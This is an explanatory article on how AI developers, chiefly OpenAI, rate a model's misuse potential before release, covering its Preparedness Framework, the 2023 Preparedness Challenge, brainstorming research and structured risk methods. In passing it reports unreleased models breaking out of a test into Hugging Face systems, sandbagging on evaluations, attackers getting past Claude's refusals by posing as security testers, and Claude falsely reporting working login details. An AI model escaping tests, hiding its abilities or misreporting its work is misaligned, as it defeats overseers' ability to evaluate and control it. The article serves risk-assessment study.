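# How AI developers rate a model's potential for misuse before release

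## What a pre-release misuse assessment covers

A pre-release misuse assessment is a developer's estimate of how much a new AI model would help someone cause severe harm, compared with what that person could do without it. Companies make these estimates for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its procedure in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have written comparable documents.

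### One ability, two users

Suppose a biologist describes the procedure for a failed experiment to a language model, which suggests a likely cause and a fix. The same answer would help someone who was trying to make a weapon and had run into the same problem, and it may be impossible to tell from the question which of them is asking.

OpenAI's biology evaluations include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal purposes, places the troubleshooting of common failures in its lowest tier of concern. The next tier up covers expert-like help that makes the troubleshooting succeed and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. A developer therefore has to establish whether a model can troubleshoot, and also who would get further with its help and how much further.

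Troubleshooting is a *dual-use capability*, meaning that people can use it for legitimate work or to cause harm. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) used the term more narrowly, for models with both commercial uses and "military or proliferation applications" (proliferation is the spread of weapons). Under either definition, a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous capability, because legitimate users such as biologists need it too.

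*Uplift* is the increase in what a person can achieve with access to a model. The *baseline* that testers compare against is the tools and knowledge the person would have anyway, such as the internet without AI. The same 2023 update includes an early comparison of this kind. Red-teamers, who test a model by acting as an adversary would, chose a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and researched them both with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without reducing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own for someone to obtain such a weapon. Unlike a test score alone, this result compares the model with a baseline, but it is limited evidence because OpenAI did not say how many testers or questions it used, and faster research does not show that someone could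 build a working weapon.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to the risk that would exist without it. It can be low even when uplift is high. For example, a new model might give users much more help than the internet does but add little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak protections.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines *severe harm* as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles smaller harms through its other safety work. The legal companion document has a much lower threshold and covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

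A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and where a model would help them. For the failed experiment, it might describe someone with some training in biology but little laboratory experience, who knows roughly what to do and keeps getting stuck. *Safeguards* are measures that stop people from using a capable model to cause harm. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, limiting access to trusted users, and protecting the model from theft. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

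### Ability, use and harm

A model's abilities, how someone would use them, and the harm that would follow are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the others. A good score on troubleshooting questions is evidence of ability, but whether a dangerous person would use the model depends on their motives, whether they can get past its refusals, and whether another tool would be easier. Even if they use it, their attempt to cause harm may fail because they lack materials or equipment, or because somebody notices.

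OpenAI's account of its image generator DALL-E 3 shows how easily ability, use and harm can be confused. Red-teamers checked whether the system could supply visual information for making or acquiring weapons of the same four kinds, and found minimal risk. OpenAI attributed this to inaccurate output, refusals, and the further access and "ingredients" that an attacker would still need. Inaccuracy limits the model's ability, and a better model would remove it. Refusals limit use, but only until someone finds a way around them. The missing ingredients keep use from leading to harm, and no change to the model supplies them. A finding of minimal risk is likely to become outdated much sooner if it rests mainly on inaccuracy than if it rests on missing ingredients, so readers need to know which reason it depends on.

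Pre-release tests most directly measure what a model can do. Developers have to assess the other factors in its potential for misuse by reasoning from a threat model and by testing how well the safeguards work.

### The steps in order

Developers differ in the details, but the work runs roughly as follows.

1. Staff and outside experts imagine how someone could use a model to cause severe harm.
2. The developer chooses which areas of capability to track.
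3. For each area it sets thresholds, written descriptions of the level of ability at which it will require safeguards.
4. Testers measure the model, trying to draw out its full ability.
5. Reviewers rate the model by judging whether it has reached a threshold.
6. The developer applies safeguards and checks that they work.
7. The company's leaders decide whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model.

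At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI reviews its list of tracked areas periodically, or when it learns something significant, but it repeats the testing for each release that the framework covers. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also covers some changes to models already in use, such as letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights, the numbers that make the model work, which anyone could then copy and alter. It covers small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

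Work on safeguards can also begin before a model is finished. OpenAI says it will start this work before making a formal determination if a model looks likely to cross a threshold. For models at Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, it requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release them, since the most capable models can be dangerous while still inside the company.

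### How OpenAI's version developed

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in its update of 26 October 2023, along with a framework that the team would write. It already had a narrower joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which approved releases above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the board's first case. Other organisations at the time called documents like the framework a "Responsible Scaling Policy". OpenAI chose a different name, reasoning that a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms.

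OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December and tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The Preparedness team was to score each category from low to critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative. The team was also to watch for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk not yet on the list.

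In the beta, OpenAI called the scores levels of *risk* but defined most of them by what a model could do. It addressed who would use the ability, and with what result, mainly in the short rationales beside each definition. This weakness matters for everything built on the beta.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, separated capability from safeguards. High and Critical became capability thresholds, and OpenAI now assesses safeguards in a separate report. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because, it explained, they had played no operational part in its work. It also removed persuasion from the framework, moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, and made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category. The new version is clearer that a High rating means a model has reached a described level of ability, and that the rating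 does not establish how dangerous its release would be.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* came out on 28 May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Within weeks, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules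 post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. That description is only partly fair, because the categories and rating scale changed in 2025, though OpenAI kept much of the 2023 wording for Critical cyber capability.

The timing of the Critical rating is more awkward for OpenAI than its choice of verb. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, gave Astra that rating but still linked to the 2025 update. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI was using the same label in November.

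The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the account. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety. A reasonable case for the arrangement is that it puts the people who judge a risk closer to the people who build the model, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is answerable for a rating.

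### Other developers, and harm without a malicious user

OpenAI credits METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing Responsible Scaling Policies. It also says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* informed its criteria for choosing what to track. Because the companies have read one another's work, the similarities among these documents are only weak evidence that their shared approach is right.

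The assessments also cover harm from a *misaligned* model, one that acts against its developer's intentions without a malicious user directing it. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for misuse and misalignment. Refusing harmful requests protects against malicious users but does little to stop a model from taking harmful actions nobody requested.

Misalignment still matters to misuse ratings. The skill that lets a model break into a company's systems during a test would be just as useful to a criminal, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face is also evidence about potential misuse. A misaligned model could also make the ratings inaccurate. OpenAI lists *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently under test than it would in real use, among the problems it is researching. A model that hid its ability in biology would get too low a rating, and its developer might then release it without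 the safeguards that an accurate rating would have required. OpenAI proposes finding test methods that overcome the concealment or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

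## Brainstorming worst-case uses

Before testers can measure whether a model helps with a harmful task, somebody has to think of the task. Records of past misuse suggest some tasks, but they don't cover harms that have never happened. OpenAI acknowledges in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that its experience with released models is informative about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may call for safeguards before anyone has caused it. Developers therefore ask people to imagine what they would do as attackers.

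The least structured way to identify worst-case uses is *open-ended brainstorming*, in which people imagine harmful uses without a fixed procedure for covering the possibilities. A company can ask its own staff, invited specialists, or the public for ideas. OpenAI asked the public in late 2023.

### The Preparedness Challenge

OpenAI launched the AI Preparedness Challenge in the same post that announced its Preparedness team. It wanted to identify "less obvious areas of concern" and to find new team members among the strongest entrants. Up to ten winners would each get $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's API, the paid service that gives programmers access to its models. Entries closed on 31 December.

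On the entry form, OpenAI told people to imagine they were a malicious actor with unrestricted access to four of its models: Whisper (speech transcription), Voice (text to speech), GPT-4V (GPT-4 with the ability to interpret images) and DALL-E 3 (image generation). It asked for "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse of the model". Entrants could propose their own category or pick one that the new team already planned to track. In OpenAI's one example, an attacker uses the models to trick workers at an infrastructure site into installing malware that shuts down the power grid.

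The access was imaginary, so nobody had to show that the models could do what an entry described. Because it was also "unrestricted", nobody had to explain how an attacker would get past the models' refusals.

The form had space for an answer of up to 20 words, another of up to 100, and a link to a PDF of no more than three pages. OpenAI then asked entrants to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team and to give two more answers, of up to 300 and 150 words. In one of these, entrants had to propose an experiment to "(ethically and legally) measure the true feasibility and potential severity" of their own scenario, assuming ample resources and the ability to run studies in which people work with AI. A commenter copied this question under an Effective Altruism Forum post by leopold, an OpenAI employee.

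Measuring how often an attack would succeed is harder than thinking one up. Someone who imagined AI-generated phone calls fooling power-station staff would have to find out how often such calls work, perhaps by recruiting volunteers and comparing the AI with human callers. The question also resembles the work a successful applicant would do.

### What OpenAI received

OpenAI received hundreds of submissions in half a dozen languages. It awarded ten prizes and listed nine of the winning ideas by title. Two concerned medicine: blocking people's access to care, and interfering with a patient's dosage. The others were:

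- starting a financial crisis in a strategically important country
- causing plane crashes
- running cyberattacks that disable victims' computers and demand payment
- finding targets for blackmail and scams
- identifying private information
- helping to reverse-engineer classified or sensitive information
- using *prompt injection*, which means slipping an attacker's instructions into the text a model reads, to draw out dangerous responses

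Some of these examples don't fit the word "catastrophic" well. OpenAI's beta framework, published while the Challenge was still open, defined catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms that OpenAI later used for severe harm. A financial crisis could meet that definition. Blackmail and scams would meet it only on an enormous scale, and prompt injection is a technique whose harm depends on what the attacker gains from it.

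OpenAI asked for probable misuse, but it graded entries on technical rigor, uniqueness, scale of potential damage and clarity. When it announced the winners, it described the aim as finding "unique, but still plausible" risks, and plausible is a weaker requirement than probable. Grading on technical rigor helps somewhat, because a working demonstration is evidence that an attack is feasible, but it isn't evidence that anyone would want to carry out the attack or would prefer it to something easier. Judges using these criteria could well have ranked an ingenious but unlikely attack above one that was more likely but less original.

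This is defensible if the purpose was to find uses OpenAI had overlooked, since obvious answers would have helped little and staff could estimate probabilities afterwards. But it means the winning entries are ideas to investigate rather than a ranking of the most dangerous uses of AI.

OpenAI said the top entries included proofs of concept for their ideas and explained what an attacker would gain over an approach without AI. That explanation is an informal argument about uplift.

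Roughly 70% of entrants emphasised that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive, with scenarios about online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. One public example is oscaem's *preparedness-challenge*, a proof of concept about influencing public perception. None of the nine published titles mentions persuasion outright, although scams and blackmail may well depend on it. One possible reason is that so many entries on the same theme lost marks for uniqueness.

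The 70% figure is weak evidence that persuasion was the greatest danger, because OpenAI had named it as a category in the launch post, offered entrants tools for producing speech and images, and given them an example that depended on deceiving people. OpenAI said at the time that it was studying how persuasive AI is. By the time it dropped persuasion from the framework, its recent models had already reached the "medium" level in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

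### What one entry contained

Joseph Lucas put his entry online, and his name is not among the nine that OpenAI listed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Challenge*, Lucas (2023) imagined a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that would follow a chosen group of people across their devices and online accounts. He used members of the US Congress as his example. Existing worms instead spread to any machine that has a particular flaw.

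He divided the attack into stages, from identifying members of the group to moving from one victim to the next, and sketched how language models might handle each stage. He then described an outcome in which members of Congress lose access to their bank accounts and their work, investigators cannot tell who is responsible, and the worm keeps spreading after some software companies have fixed the flaws it used.

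Lucas's explanation of why this had not already happened is the most useful part for an assessor. He argued that worms are hard to write and update and that new flaws are hard to find, but that a sufficiently advanced model might overcome both difficulties. If so, less capable attackers could run campaigns that only the most capable hacking groups could run before. This is the beginning of a threat model because it identifies the obstacle an attacker faces and the point at which a model would help.

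Lucas gave no probability for the scenario and did not measure how far an attacker would get with or without a model. He said a good deal about the targets but very little about the attacker's motives, skill or money. He described serious disruption without estimating deaths or financial losses, so it is hard to say whether the scenario would count as catastrophic. He also did not publish an experiment plan with it. Some of these gaps are due to the format, as Lucas noted that the length limit had constrained him.

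In May 2024 he added a comment saying that the idea was still a valid concern. He thought models had become faster and better at handling speech and images, and that new research on AI agents had made the task simpler than in his original design. This was his judgement rather than a test result, but it shows that an unchanged scenario can become more credible as models improve.

### The search for "unknown unknowns"

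OpenAI described the Challenge as part of its "unknown unknowns" work stream, which made up for a weakness in how it had chosen its categories. In the beta framework, OpenAI said it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. This lets testers watch four areas of capability instead of many separate scenarios, but it offers no protection against a scenario that nobody envisioned. OpenAI conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

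OpenAI therefore made a continual search for missing categories one of the beta's five main elements. The Preparedness team was to follow new research and watch for misuse of released models. If it found a missing category, it would draft a change to the framework and set out the evidence for and against it. The proposal would then go through the usual review by the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership, with a fast track for severe risks that developed quickly. The beta gave much more detail on how to process ideas than on how to come up with them, and the Challenge was one attempt to address this.

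In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk he gave as head of the Preparedness team, Aleksander Madry (2023) called elaborate scenarios "extremely useful" for widening the range of risks his team considered. The team then had to use evidence to establish whether a risk was real, and he thought it needed an especially good basis for saying that a risk was not real yet. He also doubted that thinking alone would be enough. Some unknowns, he said, would emerge only when the public began using a model. OpenAI's policy of releasing models carefully and learning from their use was partly a response to this. That policy is risky for the worst harms, because the first case could itself be a catastrophe. In the same talk, Madry warned against discovering a dangerous ability too late to act.

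Madry described his team's subject as "bad people doing bad things with AI". A separate team, Superalignment, worked on AI systems that might harm people on their own. In the Challenge, the attacker was likewise a person, so the question did not cover events like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which no malicious user ordered.

Version 2 of the framework has no "unknown unknowns" element. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the removal, saying the element "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The claim that OpenAI ignored it is overstated, because OpenAI ran a public contest, though a contest of about two months falls far short of a continual process.

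The exercise's effect on the framework is hard to find. All three Tracked Categories in version 2 descend from categories in the beta, and none of the nine winning titles became a category. The entries may still have influenced tests within the existing categories. OpenAI said the exercise had helped it "surface new types of risk" but did not say which types were new.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI relies on what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and signals and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. OpenAI also introduced Research Categories, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents as a way to keep up with emerging capabilities. These are areas that OpenAI already knows it should study, such as sandbagging and nuclear threats, so they are a poor substitute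 for looking for risks it has missed.

The beta explicitly assigned one team to look for missing categories. Version 2 instead promises periodic reviews, a commitment that is easier to meet without looking very hard. There is still a reasonable case for the change, because a duty to look for unknown risks is difficult to carry out and almost impossible to audit, and the broader assessment could turn up the same risks.

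### Asking experts

Developers also consult specialists about worst-case uses. A specialist may think of routes to harm that an outsider would miss, and can often see at once why an outsider's idea would fail.

Brainstorming worst-case uses overlaps with testing. Before red-teamers could compare GPT-4 with search engines, they had to choose the questions, and so decide which parts of the problem deserved attention. They could learn nothing from the comparison about the parts they left out.

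OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 now describes a more formal arrangement, in which the company uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and develop scenarios and threat models, with advice from outside experts where appropriate. Testers then run evaluations aimed at those scenarios, and reviewers check the findings with the help of red-teaming and further expert consultation. OpenAI does not describe the structured processes, so it is hard to tell how far they go beyond brainstorming. At Google DeepMind, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) likewise wrote that the third version of the company's safety framework built on continuing collaboration with experts.

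A small group of experts can share the same blind spots. After Madry's talk, an audience member pointed out that the Safety Advisory Group would consist entirely of OpenAI staff. Madry replied that the group would also get outside input, and that even brilliant people fall into groupthink if they are few and have had similar experiences. Zvi wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no small team of testers, however skilled, can draw out everything that internet users will find once a model is public.

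OpenAI has since made at least one more open call, this time for attacks on a real model, gpt-oss-20b. Holistic AI (2025), one of the winners, reported that more than 600 teams or individuals submitted work to the red-teaming contest.

### What brainstorming does well

Brainstorming costs developers little money. The Challenge prizes had a total face value of $250,000, and OpenAI paid them in credits for its own service. In return, it got hundreds of ideas, some with working demonstrations, and a pool of possible recruits.

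The contest also draws on many kinds of knowledge. The winning titles cover finance, aviation, medicine and computer security, and a developer is unlikely to employ people who have worked in all of these fields. Someone who has worked in a hospital may see a weakness in how staff set doses that a programmer would not think of.

Brainstorming can also begin before there is a model to test. Lucas was writing partly about models that did not exist yet. Early warning is valuable because some protections, such as stronger security, take a long time to put in place, as OpenAI noted in the beta.

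According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, people had already proposed hypothetical ways AI might help someone create a biological threat, but a shortage of evaluations and data made it hard to judge whether any were viable. OpenAI then designed an evaluation to measure whether models could meaningfully increase malicious actors' access to dangerous biological information.

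## Why open-ended brainstorming misses risks, and what structured methods add

A long list of imagined misuses can still have large gaps. In OpenAI's Challenge, most entrants stressed the danger of persuasion. Psychologists' experiments since the 1950s on how people produce and judge ideas suggest several reasons why an open-ended search would miss risks. Many of these experiments used students and everyday topics, so the findings don't all apply equally well to a panel of biosecurity specialists.

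### Groups lose ideas while members wait to speak

The usual rules of brainstorming come from a book by Alex Osborn, who told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on one another's suggestions and hold back criticism. He claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958, researchers tested this by comparing groups of four with *nominal groups*, in which people worked alone and their ideas were pooled, counting repeated ideas once. The nominal groups came up with nearly twice as many ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

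Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the last one, 60 psychology students spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat together and talked. Others sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another group member was speaking, and some of these students had to stay silent until every light was off.

| How the four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
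|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking whenever they liked | 103 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106 |

People who could speak freely produced about twice as many ideas as people who had to take turns. Whether the turn-takers could hear one another made no significant difference, so distraction doesn't seem to be the main problem. Each average comes from only three groups, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap is large and agrees with the earlier studies. Later meta-analysis of many experiments found bigger losses in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas aloud instead of writing them down.

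A shortage of time doesn't explain the loss either, because the groups that shared a room talked for only 73% of the session. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that waiting to voice an idea interferes with thinking of the next one.

Diehl and Stroebe also describe an older experiment that more closely resembles an expert panel. Participants suggested the fewest ideas, and reported feeling more inhibited, when the experimenters had told them that everyone else in their group had experience of brainstorming groups. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that these participants held back because they thought the group could manage without them. A junior virologist on a panel of senior ones might hold back for the same reason.

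Specialists in a meeting still have to take turns, so they probably lose ideas while waiting too. It's harder to say how many, because a panel may work for days and its members can write to each other between meetings. It's also unclear whether the lost ideas are important. Most of the experiments counted ideas, and Diehl and Stroebe found no consistent pattern in the studies that looked at average quality or the number of good ideas. An assessor looking for the one route to harm that everyone else has overlooked may care little about the total number of ideas.

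People can easily avoid this problem by writing down their ideas separately before they meet. The Challenge avoided it because entrants submitted their ideas individually, but it was still vulnerable to the other problems.

### People don't notice what a list leaves out

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of whether people notice gaps in a list of possible failures. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. Its branches included causes such as a flat battery or trouble with the fuel system, and a final branch covered "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

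Some participants saw a version that left out several major branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the share assigned to that category should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but participants raised it only to about 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing. This is probably because people judge whether a list is complete by how easily they can think of something to add, and seeing the listed items makes it harder to think of others.

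This finding probably applies to experts, because the mechanics made the same mistake as everyone else. Someone reviewing a list with headings for cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion may think it is nearly complete when it isn't. OpenAI named the categories it planned to track, then invited the public to suggest others. A developer that wanted to find gaps could ask at least some people for ideas before showing them its categories.

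### Detailed stories seem likelier than they are

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed event as more probable than a broader event that includes it. In one study, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Adding the invasion cannot raise the probability, because relations could also break down without it, yet the second group's estimates were about three times as high.

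The same error can affect misuse scenarios, which usually have many steps. Each extra step makes a scenario easier to picture, even though it also makes the scenario less likely to happen. If an attacker has to complete five steps, and has an 80% chance at each one if the earlier ones worked, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The Challenge encouraged detail by rewarding technical rigor, but a detailed entry may lead readers to worry too much about one story and too little about the broader danger. Lucas's worm, for example, was aimed at members of Congress. Models are more likely to make worms of some kind easier to write than to make that specific one easier, and a developer that tested only for his version could miss the others.

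### People converge on familiar threats

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public accounts of red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. They found that developers often gave testers broad instructions, hoping different people would explore different risks. But some testers with limited time kept probing the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, so they had little reason to try anything difficult, and Feffer and colleagues warned that more complex risks might remain completely untested. By contrast, two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release.

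Researchers also concentrated on certain risks. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while just 19 dealt only with outputs that the review considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private information. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticizes testers for focusing narrowly on technical flaws in models, even though red-teaming began in military war games as a way to challenge a whole plan.

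Shared tools can also make people's ideas more alike. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, people listed uses for a shield or an umbrella, some with Google and some without. The researchers pooled the answers of randomly drawn participants to form nominal groups of up to 20. For the umbrella, small groups did better with Google, but groups of nine or more had a greater variety of ideas without it. For the shield, groups without Google did better at every size. The people using Google had presumably found many of the same answers. A panel whose members all consulted the same language model might have a similar problem, although this experiment didn't test that.

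Feffer and colleagues suggested that a crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources might explore a wider range of risks, but none of their six cases involved such a crowd. The Challenge came fairly close, although entrants only imagined having access to the models, and they still converged on persuasion. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because OpenAI had prompted them with that category.

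### Nobody can tell when the search is finished

Brainstorming produces a list but no measure of how complete it is. A session usually ends when people run out of time or ideas, but running out of ideas is poor evidence that they have thought of everything. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiment on brainstorming about unemployment, groups that had to take turns generally felt they had enough time, yet they produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak freely.

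A team might instead stop when new suggestions start to repeat old ones. This is more sensible, but it only works well if the participants draw on different knowledge. People who have read the same news stories will start repeating each other long before they have covered the possible misuses.

Feffer and colleagues recommended that red-teamers report any significant areas they knowingly left untested. These disclosures would help readers avoid mistaking a narrow exercise for a broad one, but they can't include areas that nobody thought of.

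### Comparing imagined misuse with documented misuse

The Challenge's winning ideas are now old enough to compare with what people have done since. One of the most important cases is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said it detected the campaign in September, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The operators got past the model's refusals by pretending to be running defensive security tests. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained login details that didn't work.

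None of the nine winning titles that OpenAI published describes state espionage or a model carrying out most of an intrusion. The closest are the ideas about ransom attacks and reverse-engineering classified information. The contest question may partly explain this, because it offered entrants speech and image models at a time when few people used AI tools that could work through a long programming task. OpenAI did better at a more general level, since cybersecurity was on its list before the contest began. Lucas's unlisted entry also came close, describing language models that handle each stage of an attack.

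Some of the winning titles were clearly good choices. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to expose it. It also reported that someone had sold ransomware developed with Claude's help. These cases match the titles about ransom attacks and about blackmail and scams quite well. Prompt injection was also a good choice, since security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated it against released products.

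That makes three hits out of nine. The idea about identifying private information is hard to score because people can do this in many ways, and investigators may not know whether AI helped. The other five concern a financial crisis, plane crashes, access to medical care, drug dosages and classified information, and none matches a well-known incident. Counting all five as misses would be unfair because such attacks may still happen, safeguards may have prevented some, and a victim may not know that an attacker used a model.

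Many entrants emphasised persuasion, and they were right that people would try to use AI for it. OpenAI has since reported political influence campaigns that used its models, but generally found little sign that they reached large audiences. These entrants seem to have predicted the type of misuse better than its effect.

Other harms don't appear in the published titles. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) listed nonconsensual AI-generated pornography among the harms that already existed. The omission is understandable because the contest was about catastrophes. The paper also divides the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into misuse, accidents and structural risks, which arise from forces such as competition between companies. OpenAI asked only about misuse, which left out harms with no malicious user, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

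The comparison is a weak test of brainstorming because it covers only nine titles, chosen partly for originality. AI companies are also most likely to discover misuse on their own services. None of these cases came near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so they can't show whether the winners identified the right catastrophes.

### Structured methods, using a stolen exam as an example

Structured methods give people a procedure for working through possibilities. Suppose a school wants to know how pupils might see an exam paper before the exam. A teacher writes the paper on a computer, the school office prints it, and an exams officer locks the copies in a cabinet and later takes them to the hall.

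An *attack tree* starts with an attacker's goal and works backwards. The school puts "see the paper early" at the top and alternative routes below it, such as getting into the teacher's computer or opening the cabinet. Under the cabinet route are three steps, all required: finding out where the cabinet is, getting a key, and entering the room when it's empty. To build the tree, the school needs to know the goal and how its own arrangements work. The tree then shows where one lock would block several routes. It leaves out accidents, such as a teacher emailing the paper to the class, because they have no attacker.

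A *kill chain* runs in the other direction and divides a typical attack into stages in the order they happen. The pupil learns where the copies are, gets in, photographs a page and shares it. Each stage is a point where the school could detect or stop the attack. A kill chain is less useful against an attacker who skips stages, such as a pupil who finds a copy on a bus.

*HAZOP*, short for hazard and operability study, came from the chemical industry. A team describes how each step of a process should work and then applies a set of guide words to it, looking for ways it could go wrong. Applying four of the words to the printing of the exam gives results like these:

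| Guide word | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| No | The office doesn't print the paper, so the teacher makes copies at a shop |
| More | The office prints too many copies and leaves the spares by the machine |
| Early | The office prints the paper weeks ahead, leaving more time for a theft |
| Other than | The teacher sends the file to the printer in the library |

The result is a table of deviations with their causes and consequences. The team also knows it is finished once it has checked every combination of step and guide word. But HAZOP covers only the process the team has described. If the description begins at the printer, the team will miss a pupil who reads the paper over the teacher's shoulder. The team may also miss harm that requires several things to go wrong at once.

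*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, looks at how people and machines control a system. Koessler and Schuett explain that an organisation first lists the outcomes it wants to avoid and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who controls what and how they find out what is happening. Analysts look for ways control could become unsafe, such as when someone fails to act, acts in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. In their aviation example, the crew doesn't brake by hand when the automatic brakes aren't working well enough.

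STPA might help the school notice that exam papers can leak even when nobody steals them and everyone follows the procedure. Suppose that one class sits the exam on Monday and another sits the same paper on Tuesday. The exams officer releases both sets of papers on schedule, but the procedure is unsafe because the Monday pupils can tell their friends what was on the exam. STPA produces a list of such unsafe actions and their possible causes. It is hard to learn, has no standard form, and covers only the system that the analysts have drawn, so the school's analysis would miss a website selling stolen exams if the site was outside its diagram.

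The *Delphi method* gathers expert opinion in rounds. The school sends the same questions to ten exams officers, who answer separately and give their reasons. It then shares the answers without names and lets everyone revise their own. According to Koessler and Schuett, organisations usually run two to four rounds, until people agree or stop changing their minds. Nobody has to wait to speak or contradict a senior colleague in public. But the experts may all lack the same knowledge, and an unusual idea could disappear as they move towards agreement. Organisations mostly use Delphi to estimate how likely events are, so its use in finding new risks is more limited.

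The school could also build a *scenario list from incident records* by collecting past leaks from other schools, grouping similar ones, and writing a scenario for each group. Each scenario would be based on leaks that have already happened, but the records leave out leaks that nobody discovered and methods that pupils haven't tried yet.

### How researchers have applied these methods to AI

Koessler and Schuett reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten that AI companies could use for catastrophic risks. The ten include Delphi and STPA but not HAZOP. They excluded many techniques for testing hardware reliability, which they thought mattered less for these risks. They strongly recommended Delphi but were more cautious about STPA because it takes so much time. They thought STPA was probably most useful for keeping control of an AI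 system, which makes it a better fit for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

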